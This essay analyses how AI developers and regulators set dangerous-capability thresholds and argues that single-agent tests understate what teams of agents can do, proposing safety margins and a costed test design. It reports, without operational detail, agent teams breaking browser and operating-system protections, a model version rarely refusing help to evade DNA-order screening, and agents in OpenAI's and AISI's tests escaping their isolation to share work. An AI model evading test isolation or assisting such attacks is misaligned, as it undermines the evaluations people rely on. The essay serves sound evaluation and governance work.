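| Google DeepMind: critical capability levels | Severe harm that a model helps people to cause, or research that it automates | Early-warning tests of each model | Scaffolding meant to resemble likely products |
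| EU AI Act | A model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations | Training computation, then the developer's own tests | Under the Code of Practice, scaffolds that match likely misuse and planned products |
| California's act | A model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Training computation, then the developer's own thresholds | The developer decides |

### Anthropic's weapons thresholds

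Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB‑1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. A model crosses CB‑2 if it can replace the rare experts whose knowledge is now the main obstacle to making new kinds of weapons, so that "a well-resourced team" using the model could do everything from design to release.

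The team in that phrase is a team of people, and Anthropic's wording doesn't limit how they use the model. They could run hundreds of copies for months in a scaffold they wrote themselves, so CB‑2 as worded covers agent teams.

The tests cover much less. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that its assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". For some models it adds expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and trials that measure how much the model helps people. It did neither for Opus 5, because the model did not go beyond what Claude Mythos 5 could already do.

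Two automated tests were relevant to CB‑2, both developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model received RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, predicted the scores of other sequences, and designed new ones intended to score highly. It had two hours of tool use, one million tokens and eight attempts. In the other, the model predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble. It had 24 hours, two million tokens and no internet access. Anthropic mentions no subagents in either test.

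These limits would have left a team little room to work. A million tokens is enough for only two agents to use more than 400,000 each, the point at which communication began to help in Park and colleagues' puzzle games, though that point may be different for biology. In the general capabilities chapter of the same system card, Anthropic gave a team of ten agents one million tokens each.

In one version of the RNA test, Anthropic gave a model the reports and scores of eight earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, and allowed it 24 hours and two million tokens to improve on them. This is the closest these tests come to teamwork, though information passed only from finished attempts to a new one.

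In other respects, Anthropic's testing reduced the chance of underestimating the model. The company ran the automated tests on several snapshots from the model's training and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reported the highest score. Refusals were therefore unlikely to hide what the model could do.

Opus 5 passed the notable-capability score on both tests. On the RNA task, it did better than three quarters of the 57 people who had tried it. Anthropic still concluded, based on three runs of a longer task, that the model did not cross CB‑2. In that task, a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One Opus 5 run delivered 17, and the other delivered none and produced no output for its last eight hours. In both Opus 5 runs, the model got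 stuck checking its own work.

A scaffold can sometimes prevent this kind of failure, for instance by having a second agent track the time, so the result applies to an early version of Opus 5 in that particular set-up. Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "a challenging and error-prone process" even for experienced researchers. In September 2026, Anthropic again placed its newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, above CB‑1 and below CB‑2, but with some uncertainty about CB‑2.

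The Opus 5 card covers the policy's thresholds in chapter 2 and cybersecurity in chapter 3, but it reports the tests of agent teams on web research and programming in chapter 8, on general capabilities. Anthropic does not mention these tests among the reasons for its conclusions about weapons and research.

The cybersecurity tests also used plain scaffolds. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Opus 5 had 300 turns per attempt and used the benchmark's own scaffold. Anthropic says it did not use one designed to raise scores. It also tried a version that told the model to keep going whenever it stopped early, which raised the average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps towards a full exploit. This small gain from a trivial change is weak evidence of how much a more elaborate scaffold would add.

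### A threshold for the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

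This wording covers much more than one run of one model, and so does the evidence. Anthropic used to rule out dangerous ability by showing that a model failed a set of research tasks. Opus 5 beat the highest human benchmark on all but two of them, so the company can no longer use them this way. It now relies mainly on its own experience. Staff used Opus 5 extensively before its release and judged that it was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior staff. Anthropic also tracks its models' scores on a combined index of many benchmarks and measures internally how much AI speeds up its work, though it publishes only some of those measurements.

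If staff use agent teams in their daily work, these measures capture the teams' effect without a specially designed test. The budget is also realistic, because people spend what the work is worth to them. The cost condition allows for the expense of running teams, since Anthropic counts costs within a factor of five as competitive, which presumably means up to five times what the people cost. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, agents that did a day's work for $10,000 would count, and $10,000 would pay for about 80 of the most expensive team runs in Vals AI's comparison.

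The drawback is that a sustained doubling becomes visible only after it has happened. Anthropic also can't easily attribute a speed-up to one model, because staff use several models and scaffolds at once. It checked whether its measures jumped when staff began using Opus 5, and they didn't. But a better way of organising agents could speed up research without any new model, and so without a new system card. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, which cover all its models together, are a more natural place to catch such a change.

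METR, an outside tester, also evaluated the models that Anthropic released in September, and its findings were consistent with the company's own. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a METR report on that model's capabilities (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to pass-or-fail thresholds than before and more to an overall assessment of risk.

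### How GPT‑6 Astra was rated Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of danger: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

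The Critical threshold is much harder to reach. A model meets it if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Both conditions refer to "the model". They exclude help from humans but not from other copies of the same model, and OpenAI's testing shows that the company interprets them this way.

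On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development while strengthening safeguards. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

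Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen some of the benchmark's vulnerabilities in training. On one task, Astra could not exploit the vulnerability it was given, so it recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI then built a version of the benchmark from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often on these than GPT‑5.6 Sol did, and it found two unreported vulnerabilities in the process.

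OpenAI's own experts also ran Astra against real, widely used software: a browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra received the source code, common research tools, web access and one opening instruction. It ran in the standard Codex scaffold at the "Ultra" setting, with up to 64 subagents instead of the default maximum of six.

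The team broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. Experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked for an exploit that worked on the official release. This took the team another 12 hours. In the operating system, the team found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

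At least one test of dangerous ability therefore uses a team of agents, and it contributed to the most serious cybersecurity rating that OpenAI has given. It is unclear how much the rating depended on the team, because OpenAI doesn't report a run of the same attacks by a single agent, and the lead agent may have used far fewer than the maximum of 64 agents.

Other tests suggest that the team result mattered, because the supervised attacks gave the clearest evidence that Astra could defeat hardened products. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 problems involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT‑5.6 Sol 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems. The two sets of tests differed in their targets and probably their time limits, so the subagents are only one possible reason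 for the different results.

The word "many" in the threshold also leaves room for judgement. OpenAI describes two targets of its supervised attacks but withholds their names because some systems may not have been fixed yet. Irregular also succeeded against browsers, phones and cloud databases.

*Path to Astra* describes the same attacks on the browser and the operating system as things that Astra did, without mentioning that subagents were involved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) similarly lists among the models' achievements a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, apparently from the run that used 1,000 agents. When developers credit a team's results to the model, readers can't tell which results a single agent could repeat.

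OpenAI considers combinations more explicitly when it designs safeguards. It assesses the risk of misuse for whole operations and campaigns, and notes that a user can combine individually permitted steps into a harmful whole across separate sessions, accounts and tools. It also describes its test results as a lower bound, since longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more capability.

### OpenAI's biology and research tests

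In biology, OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in making known, severe threats. Critical covers a model that helps an expert develop a new, highly dangerous threat, or that completes the whole engineering cycle without people. As with Anthropic's CB‑2, part of the wording concerns what a person can do with the model, and that part applies regardless of how many agents the person runs.

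The High tests consist mostly of questions about laboratory work, such as what went wrong in an experiment. An agent team would probably do little better on them than one model given several attempts. How OpenAI counts refusals matters more. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63.3% on 60 questions about practical know-how, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. OpenAI uses the adjusted score as a cautious upper limit and treats Astra as High.

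OpenAI tested for the Critical level with four prediction tasks, three of them new and all based on unpublished or specially prepared laboratory data. Astra did not reach the indicative threshold on any of the four.

| Task | Best Astra score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a virus shell will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
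| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear in evolving bacterial viruses (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

These tasks cover one obstacle, the design of new biological parts, and none has the model complete an engineering cycle. OpenAI calls the cutoffs for the three new tasks preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

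OpenAI's newer tests come closer to the wording of its threshold. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which GPT-6.2 Astra independently carried out part of a simulated laboratory workflow involving harmless organisms. Outside testers have mostly varied the safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of one underlying model, with different protections turned on or off. An early version with the outer protections off rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that always refused. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving access and delivering its final report, which left little time to design and tune a team of agents as well.

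OpenAI's self-improvement category is closer to Anthropic's research threshold. In the April 2025 framework, a model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold describes an effect on the whole company, but the tests measure performance on separate tasks. In one test, the model has to find 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments. GPT‑6 Astra found 78% of them, just below the level that would suggest High. In another, the model has five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model.

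In one of these tests, which covers 72 machine-learning competitions, OpenAI first runs a scaffold that uses a lot of computation on each problem, to see what strong solutions look like. It then runs the model without that scaffold and scores its solutions by how they rank against the strong ones. The scoring is therefore based on the assumption that a system built on a model can do better than the model alone, although OpenAI uses the scaffolded system only for comparison.

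In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT‑6 Astra below High for self-improvement. Eleven weeks later, it rated GPT‑6.2 Astra High, the first model with that rating it has released to the public. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the ratings, which also put both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests behind each rating from "additional informational assessments", so a test can appear in a system card without counting towards a threshold.

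### Google DeepMind's likely products

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It reaches one of the research levels if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost as the team. The first level concerns what people achieve with the model, and the second concerns the output of a whole group of researchers.

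The company runs early-warning tests on its models and sets the alert scores low enough to give notice before a model reaches a critical level. It also aims to equip models with scaffolding and other additions, so that the tests reflect the systems people will probably build. This aim comes closer to testing the composed system than Anthropic's stated process does. But "scaffolding" can mean either a web browser and a notebook or a team of agents, and the framework does not require testers to try a team.

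### Laws that count training computation

The EU's AI Act and California's act both use training computation to decide which models' developers have extra duties. Under the EU's act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's act, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Both totals include later training, such as fine-tuning.

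These limits are convenient because a developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts. But that total doesn't account for what people later build around the model. When a better scaffold nearly tripled GPT‑5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, the model's training computation stayed the same. Running a thousand copies of a model doesn't change the total either, because the model was trained only once. If a company combines two different models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the law counts each separately and both fall below the EU's limit, although together they took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

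Adding the computation that a team uses while working would not solve the problem, because even a large team's work would barely change the total. A model performs very roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number set by training) for each token it processes. If the model used a trillion parameters per token, Anthropic's enzyme search, at 215.6 million tokens, would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a twenty-thousandth of the EU's limit.

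This hardly matters at present for the most capable models, since their training almost certainly exceeds the EU's limit and they carry the extra duties anyway. It matters more for smaller models that someone might combine into a capable team. Under the EU's act, the European Commission can designate a model below the limit for these duties, using criteria that include its autonomy and the tools it can use. The designation would still apply to the model, though, and the duties would fall on its developer even if the dangerous ability came from another company's scaffold.

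The computation limit only determines who has to test. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply, describes how to test. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should bring out a model's full ability by adjusting the computation it may use, its scaffolding and its tools, and by fine-tuning and prompting it. Their effort should at least match what the relevant misusers could manage. It should also match how people will use the model, including with scaffolds and tools in products that the developer plans or that others are known to have built on similar models.

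The Code's wording on "equivalent scaffolding" comes closer to covering teams than the wording of any company framework. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agent teams, on a natural reading they should test dangerous abilities with such teams. OpenAI's supervised attacks with 64 subagents in its own coding product fit that reading well. The million-token RNA test does not, unless Anthropic can argue that a team would add nothing to it. However, the Code does not mention a number of agents or a token budget, so a developer could also read "equivalent scaffolding" as a standard set of tools for one agent.

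California's act leaves more to the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. An incident caused by a team of agents would qualify if one of them ran on such a model, but the act neither requires developers to test teams nor specifies how much computation to allow. A company can comply using the thresholds it already has. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with both California's act and the EU's Code, and it uses the same evidence for its conclusions about automated research under that framework as under its own policy.

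California's technology department must review the act's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and can recommend changes to the 10²⁶ limit. A team of smaller models would stay outside the act until the legislature adopted a definition based on something other than each model's training.

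## Do single-model thresholds understate the risk, and how could testing correct for it?

Anthropic gave one agent a million tokens to test Claude Opus 5's skill at designing RNA. OpenAI let GPT‑6 Astra use up to 64 subagents when it attacked hardened software. Each company used its results to judge whether a model had reached a dangerous level, but a test of one agent will give too low a figure if a team can do much more. The argument that this happens with today's thresholds has three premises:

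1. On some dangerous tasks, a team of agents can do more than its component model can do alone.
2. Developers mostly test the component model without a team.
3. The safety margins in developers' thresholds are too small to cover the difference.

If all three are true, a developer can release a model with ordinary safeguards while others build a team from it that exceeds the threshold. The argument fails if any of them is false.

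### Do teams do more on dangerous tasks?

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. In the attack on Hugging Face, different agents made the discoveries the break-in depended on, and outside investigators judged that one agent probably could not have matched some of the group's earlier progress. Controlled experiments are less favourable to teams. In one, three communicating agents exploited fewer flaws than three agents working separately, at about the same cost. For chemical and biological weapons, nobody appears to have published a comparison of a team with a single agent.

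Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives another reason to expect more from coordination in real attacks. Current models rarely connect findings from different fields, even when they know both findings and can follow the connection when asked about it. If one agent tells another to look for a particular type of flaw, the team may combine flaws that neither agent would have combined alone. Anderson gives no measurement of this effect.

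Even a team whose members don't help each other can outperform the single agent in a test, because testers often give that agent a small token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

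### Do testers leave teams out?

In August 2026, Anderson wrote that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do. The only two exceptions Anderson named in developers' system cards were some basic team tests of Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Neither measures a dangerous ability. Days later, OpenAI released Astra and described its supervised attacks with subagents, so the criticism no longer holds for cybersecurity at OpenAI.

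It still holds for biology, where both companies tested one model at a time. Raman and colleagues had recommended in February 2025 that testers examine how models interact and let expert attackers add any tools and scaffolding that users could foreseeably add. Their own thresholds still apply to models and not to the products that other companies build, because such a product usually has one large model at its core.

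Small token budgets are a more common problem in testing than the absence of teams. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined 12 models across seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. All ten models examined on a set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. A test with a small fixed budget therefore misses more of a new model's ability than of an old one's.

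### Do safety margins cover the difference?

A safety margin is the gap between the score that triggers action and the level the developer thinks is dangerous. In the earlier example, a model that exploited 40% of the faults stayed below a threshold of 50%, but a customer's team of agents exploited 55%. If the developer had acted at 35%, its tighter controls would have covered the customer too.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues recommended margins of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They argued that testers should treat a measured ability as a lower bound, because people will find better ways to use a model after its release. One of their examples is an early Anthropic rule, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

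That rule allows for some repetition, but a determined user can make more attempts than it allows for. If a model solves a task 9% of the time, the task counts as failed. Someone who can check each answer and tries 25 times will solve it about 91% of the time (1 − 0.91²⁵).

Other margins protect against different errors. OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as correct answers in a biology test to allow for users who get past the refusals. Raman and colleagues suggest allowing for chance by comparing the threshold with the upper end of a score's confidence interval. A model that exploits 24 faults out of 60 scores 40%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%. If the threshold is 50%, the score is below it but the upper end of the interval is above it, so a larger test is needed.

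Google DeepMind's "safety buffer" comes closer to covering teams. The company may test more often or change its alert scores "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, scored Google DeepMind only 25% for explaining how its assessments account for improvements made after training. The review found too little detail on which improvements the company had used or forecast. It also noted that such improvements scale more easily with reasoning models, since users can use more computation.

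The companies didn't base these margins on measurements of what teams add, so they can't show that the margins are wide enough. A margin of a few points would have covered most of the gains in Vals AI's software test. But in one of Park and colleagues' puzzle games, a single agent never won and teams of five won most of their runs, so no margin based on the single agent's score would have helped.

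### Can one agent do the same with more effort?

Developers can reply that a single agent often matches a team on the same budget. On randomly chosen software tasks, one agent did at least as well as a team at equal cost. On hard tasks, one extra instruction gave an older model much of a team's advantage.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones on the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. The ten short runs did better on all five benchmarks, but by only 2.8 points on mathematics and on software repair, and by 6.3 on Terminal-Bench. The advantage shrank with newer models. On the mathematics problems, GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT‑5.4 all did better with one long run.

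Scaffolds may also matter less than Starace's 28-point difference suggests. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most eight points, but that some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with an efficient scaffold, and cause more harm even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

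The reply shows that giving one agent a larger budget would reveal much of what current tests miss, but it doesn't justify tests that stop at one or two million tokens. It is also weaker for tasks where agents benefit from sharing what they learn, because McFadyen and colleagues' ten runs had no contact with each other.

### Will the next model make the team irrelevant?

Another reply is that a better model will soon do alone what a team does today. If using a team improves performance as much as three months of model progress, a test of one agent is out of date by only three months.

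However, the next model will come with its own tests and safeguards, while a team built on the current model runs under controls the developer chose when it thought the model was below the threshold. People will also build teams on the next model, and if teams keep adding the same amount, every new model's test will be three months behind. Those months matter because developers need time to prepare. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards.

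Scaffolds also improve after a developer releases a model. Starace cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train GPT‑4 cost around $50 million. The fine-tuning they reviewed typically cost less than 1% of a model's original training, and the scaffolds required no further training, so far more people can improve a model than can train one.

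Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer that hosts its model may need a smaller margin, because it can monitor what users send and receive, restrict features and limit use. It can also withdraw the model.

These measures don't work for open models, because anyone may already have a copy. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend an especially wide margin for them, such as acting when a model is halfway to expert level. They also warn against comparing each new open model only with those already available, because each release might add only a little danger but the total could grow very large.

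### Thresholds that already cover teams

Some thresholds, including Anthropic's for new weapons and for automated research, describe effects in the world, regardless of how many agents produce them. Those thresholds don't need new wording, but developers still need evidence to apply them.

Anthropic can watch for the effect directly in automated research, because its own staff would be among the first to experience it. It can't do this for weapons, where the first visible effect might be an attack. There it has to predict what a group of agents could do, mainly from tests of one agent on a small budget, so there is still a case for better tests.

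### What is a scaffold worth in months?

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a unit that is more useful than a figure such as eight benchmark points for judging how far a threshold test falls short. A technique's "compute-equivalent gain" is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. If a technique improves a model as much as five times the training computation would, its gain is 5. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some were above 20. One agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on a programming test.

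The unit works less well for agents. Davidson and colleagues' notes include another estimate for the same scaffold, about 400, extrapolated from question-answering scores. They also point out that a model without tools can't browse the web however much training it gets, so the ratio is meaningless for tasks that require browsing. They suggest comparing two agent designs instead.

For that comparison, time is a convenient unit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, track the "time horizon" of AI models. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. They find that it doubles about every 3.6 months, so after t months a horizon of H has grown to

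H × 2^(t/3.6)

If a scaffold multiplies the horizon by u, ordinary progress would take this long to do the same:

months = 3.6 × log₂(u)

Suppose a single agent completes half of all 20-hour tasks and a team built on the same model completes half of all 30-hour tasks. Then u is 1.5, and the team is about two months ahead of the single agent. The table also gives the lead under AISI's estimate that horizons on its hacking tasks double every 4.7 months.

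| The scaffold multiplies the horizon by | Months of progress, METR's rate | Months of progress, AISI's rate for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 13.2 |

The last row matches the increase from 2 to 14 hours that AISI got by raising the token limit. Raising the limit alone therefore had about the same effect as a year of progress. If a team uses more tokens than the single agent, the formula counts the effect of the extra tokens as well as that of coordination.

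The conversion assumes that the trend is steady and that METR's tasks, which are mostly software, resemble the dangerous ones. AISI's slower rate for hacking comes from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. If the 4.7-month doubling time shortened in proportion, a scaffold that doubles the horizon would be equivalent to 2.9 months of progress.

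It also assumes that u is the same for short and long tasks, which is doubtful because communication helped Park and colleagues' agents only on long runs. A team might therefore have a u below 1 on short tasks and well above 1 on long ones.

The human completion times used to calculate time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If testers measure a team and a single agent on the same tasks, such an error shifts both horizons and mostly cancels out. If they compare a team's horizon from one study with an agent's from another, a factor of 2.3 could create or hide a difference of more than four months.

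Nobody appears to have published a time horizon for agents working in parallel. The nearest measurement is from February, when METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5. One of METR's scaffolds, Triframe, consults an advisor subagent before every action. Neither company's product seemed to beat METR's scaffolds, so in this test they added no months of progress. Starace describes Triframe as a single model that plans and votes, so it is weak evidence about larger teams.

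### What could testers change?

The most direct remedy is to run dangerous-capability tests with teams as well as single agents. Testers would need to report whichever score is higher, since a badly designed team can do much worse than one agent. They would also need to design the team carefully. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues report tentative evidence that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark can beat a general-purpose one, so an off-the-shelf team may perform worse than one a skilled attacker could build. Even a good team test would miss scaffolds that nobody has invented yet and teams that include models from other companies.

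Testers could also publish a curve of score against budget instead of a single score. In a July note, METR (2026) treats the agent's score and the human's score as functions of spending, whether in money, tokens or time. Readers can then see how much an agent must spend to match a person. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding the point at which extra computation no longer lets a model solve more tasks. But one agent's curve won't show what agents gain by sharing discoveries, so testers would also need to draw a curve for a team.

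A third option is to set a safety margin in advance. Using the conversion to months, a margin of m months covers any scaffold that multiplies the horizon by up to 2^(m/3.6), so six months covers a factor of about 3.2. If a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours and that a team might double the horizon, it should act at 20 hours. The developer doesn't have to predict which scaffold will appear, but the margin fails if the gain is larger than expected. A very wide margin also restricts some models unnecessarily, which could hinder people who use them to find and repair flaws.

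Developers could accept a smaller margin if they retested models when scaffolds improve. Raman and colleagues suggest treating a small, detectable increase in ability as a reason to investigate further, but not as intolerable in itself. A developer could keep a short set of harmless tasks, run it whenever a major new scaffold appears, and repeat the full tests if the horizon rises by a quarter or more. This would miss scaffolds that attackers keep private. If the model is open, retesting can help warn defenders, but the developer can't undo the release.

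Finally, regulators could apply thresholds to deployed systems, so that a company running a thousand agents together would have to show that the whole system is below the dangerous level. This is fairly easy for OpenAI and Anthropic when they sell teams built on their own models, because they control both the model and the scaffold. It is harder for a customer, which may know its scaffold well but have no way to test for biological or hacking abilities. Criminals would ignore the rule, so it would do more to prevent accidents and careless products than deliberate attacks.

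### A test worked through

One experiment can combine several of these remedies. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can exploit half of the faults in a set of 70. The faults should have become public after the model's training data ended, and exploiting them should take a skilled person anywhere from an hour to several days. A program checks each exploit, and a run ends when an exploit succeeds. The developer uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

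It then runs two arrangements five times on every fault, for 700 runs in total. One is a single agent with $25 to spend, which summarises its notes when its context fills up and works until it succeeds or runs out of money. The other is a team of five agents with $25 between them, the same tools and a shared log of findings. The budgets are in dollars because a team rereads far more text than a single agent, and rereading is cheap.

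If the developer records how much each run had spent when it succeeded, it gets two more comparisons at no extra cost, much as McFadyen and colleagues did by reanalysing their long runs. Successes within the first $1.25 of the single agent's runs show roughly what a test with 2.5 million tokens would have found. Successes within the first $5 of all five runs on a fault show what five separate agents could do with the team's budget. The scores below are invented to show how to read the results.

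| Arrangement | Spending per attempt | Faults exploited |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, small budget | $1.25 | 40% |
| One agent, full budget | $25 | 47% |
| Five separate agents | $5 each | 45% |
| Team of five | $25 in total | 55% |

In this example, the usual test would have put the model well below the threshold. The team scores 15 points above that test's result. Seven of those points come from larger spending and eight from coordination, since neither the single agent nor the five separate agents matched the team on the same budget.

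Whether 70 faults are enough depends on how much the results vary. Suppose the variance between runs on the same fault averages 0.10 for each arrangement, and the team's true gain varies between faults with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the team's gain is then

√((2 × 0.10/5 + 0.20²) / 70) = 3.4 points

and the 95% interval is about seven points either way. Coordination would be worth between one point and 15. Doubling the number of runs per fault would narrow the interval only to about six points either way, while doubling the number of faults would narrow it to about five.

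The developer doesn't need that much precision to decide on safeguards, because the team scores above 50% and people can build the same team. Even the single agent's 47% would call for more testing under Raman and colleagues' rule, because its interval extends about ten points either way. The precise comparison matters for deciding how to test the next model. If coordination adds almost nothing, testing a single agent with a large budget is enough.

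The developer also has to keep the agents apart. In OpenAI's and AISI's tests, agents that were supposed to be isolated found ways to share their work. Sharing would turn the five separate agents into a team, so each run needs its own network and accounts, and the testers should delete everything it leaves behind.

A program often can't confirm that a biological design works. This would affect both arrangements, since agents benefit from learning whether an answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it did not. A biology version of the test should allow only as many designs as a real group could check in a laboratory.

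### What it would cost

Running the agents would cost at most $17,500 (700 runs at $25 each), and less if many runs succeed early. This assumes a price of about 50 cents per million tokens, roughly the rate in Vals AI's most expensive team runs, so each $25 run could use 50 million tokens. At $2 per million, the same number of tokens across all 700 runs would cost $70,000.

Preparation would probably cost more. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study. If the developer spends three weeks on the single agent and three on the team, at $10,000 a week, that comes to $60,000. Practice runs on a separate set of faults might cost another $17,500, for a total of about $95,000. This is about 0.2% of Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the cost of the computing used to train GPT‑4.

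Converting the results into months would add to the cost, because the developer would need to know how long a person takes on each fault. If the faults take ten hours on average and an expert costs $250 an hour, one human attempt at each would cost $175,000. Asking experts to estimate the times would be far cheaper but less reliable.

The price of testing will rise as models handle longer tasks. AISI finds that an hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. At a billion tokens per run, the 700 runs would cost $350,000. AISI estimates that doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens it needs by between 1.6 and 2. METR's horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so the cost of a test that keeps up could double in as little as 3.6 months unless tokens get cheaper. AISI is therefore developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper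 ones. These predictions would have to be checked separately for teams, because a team's scores may rise with spending differently from a single agent's.
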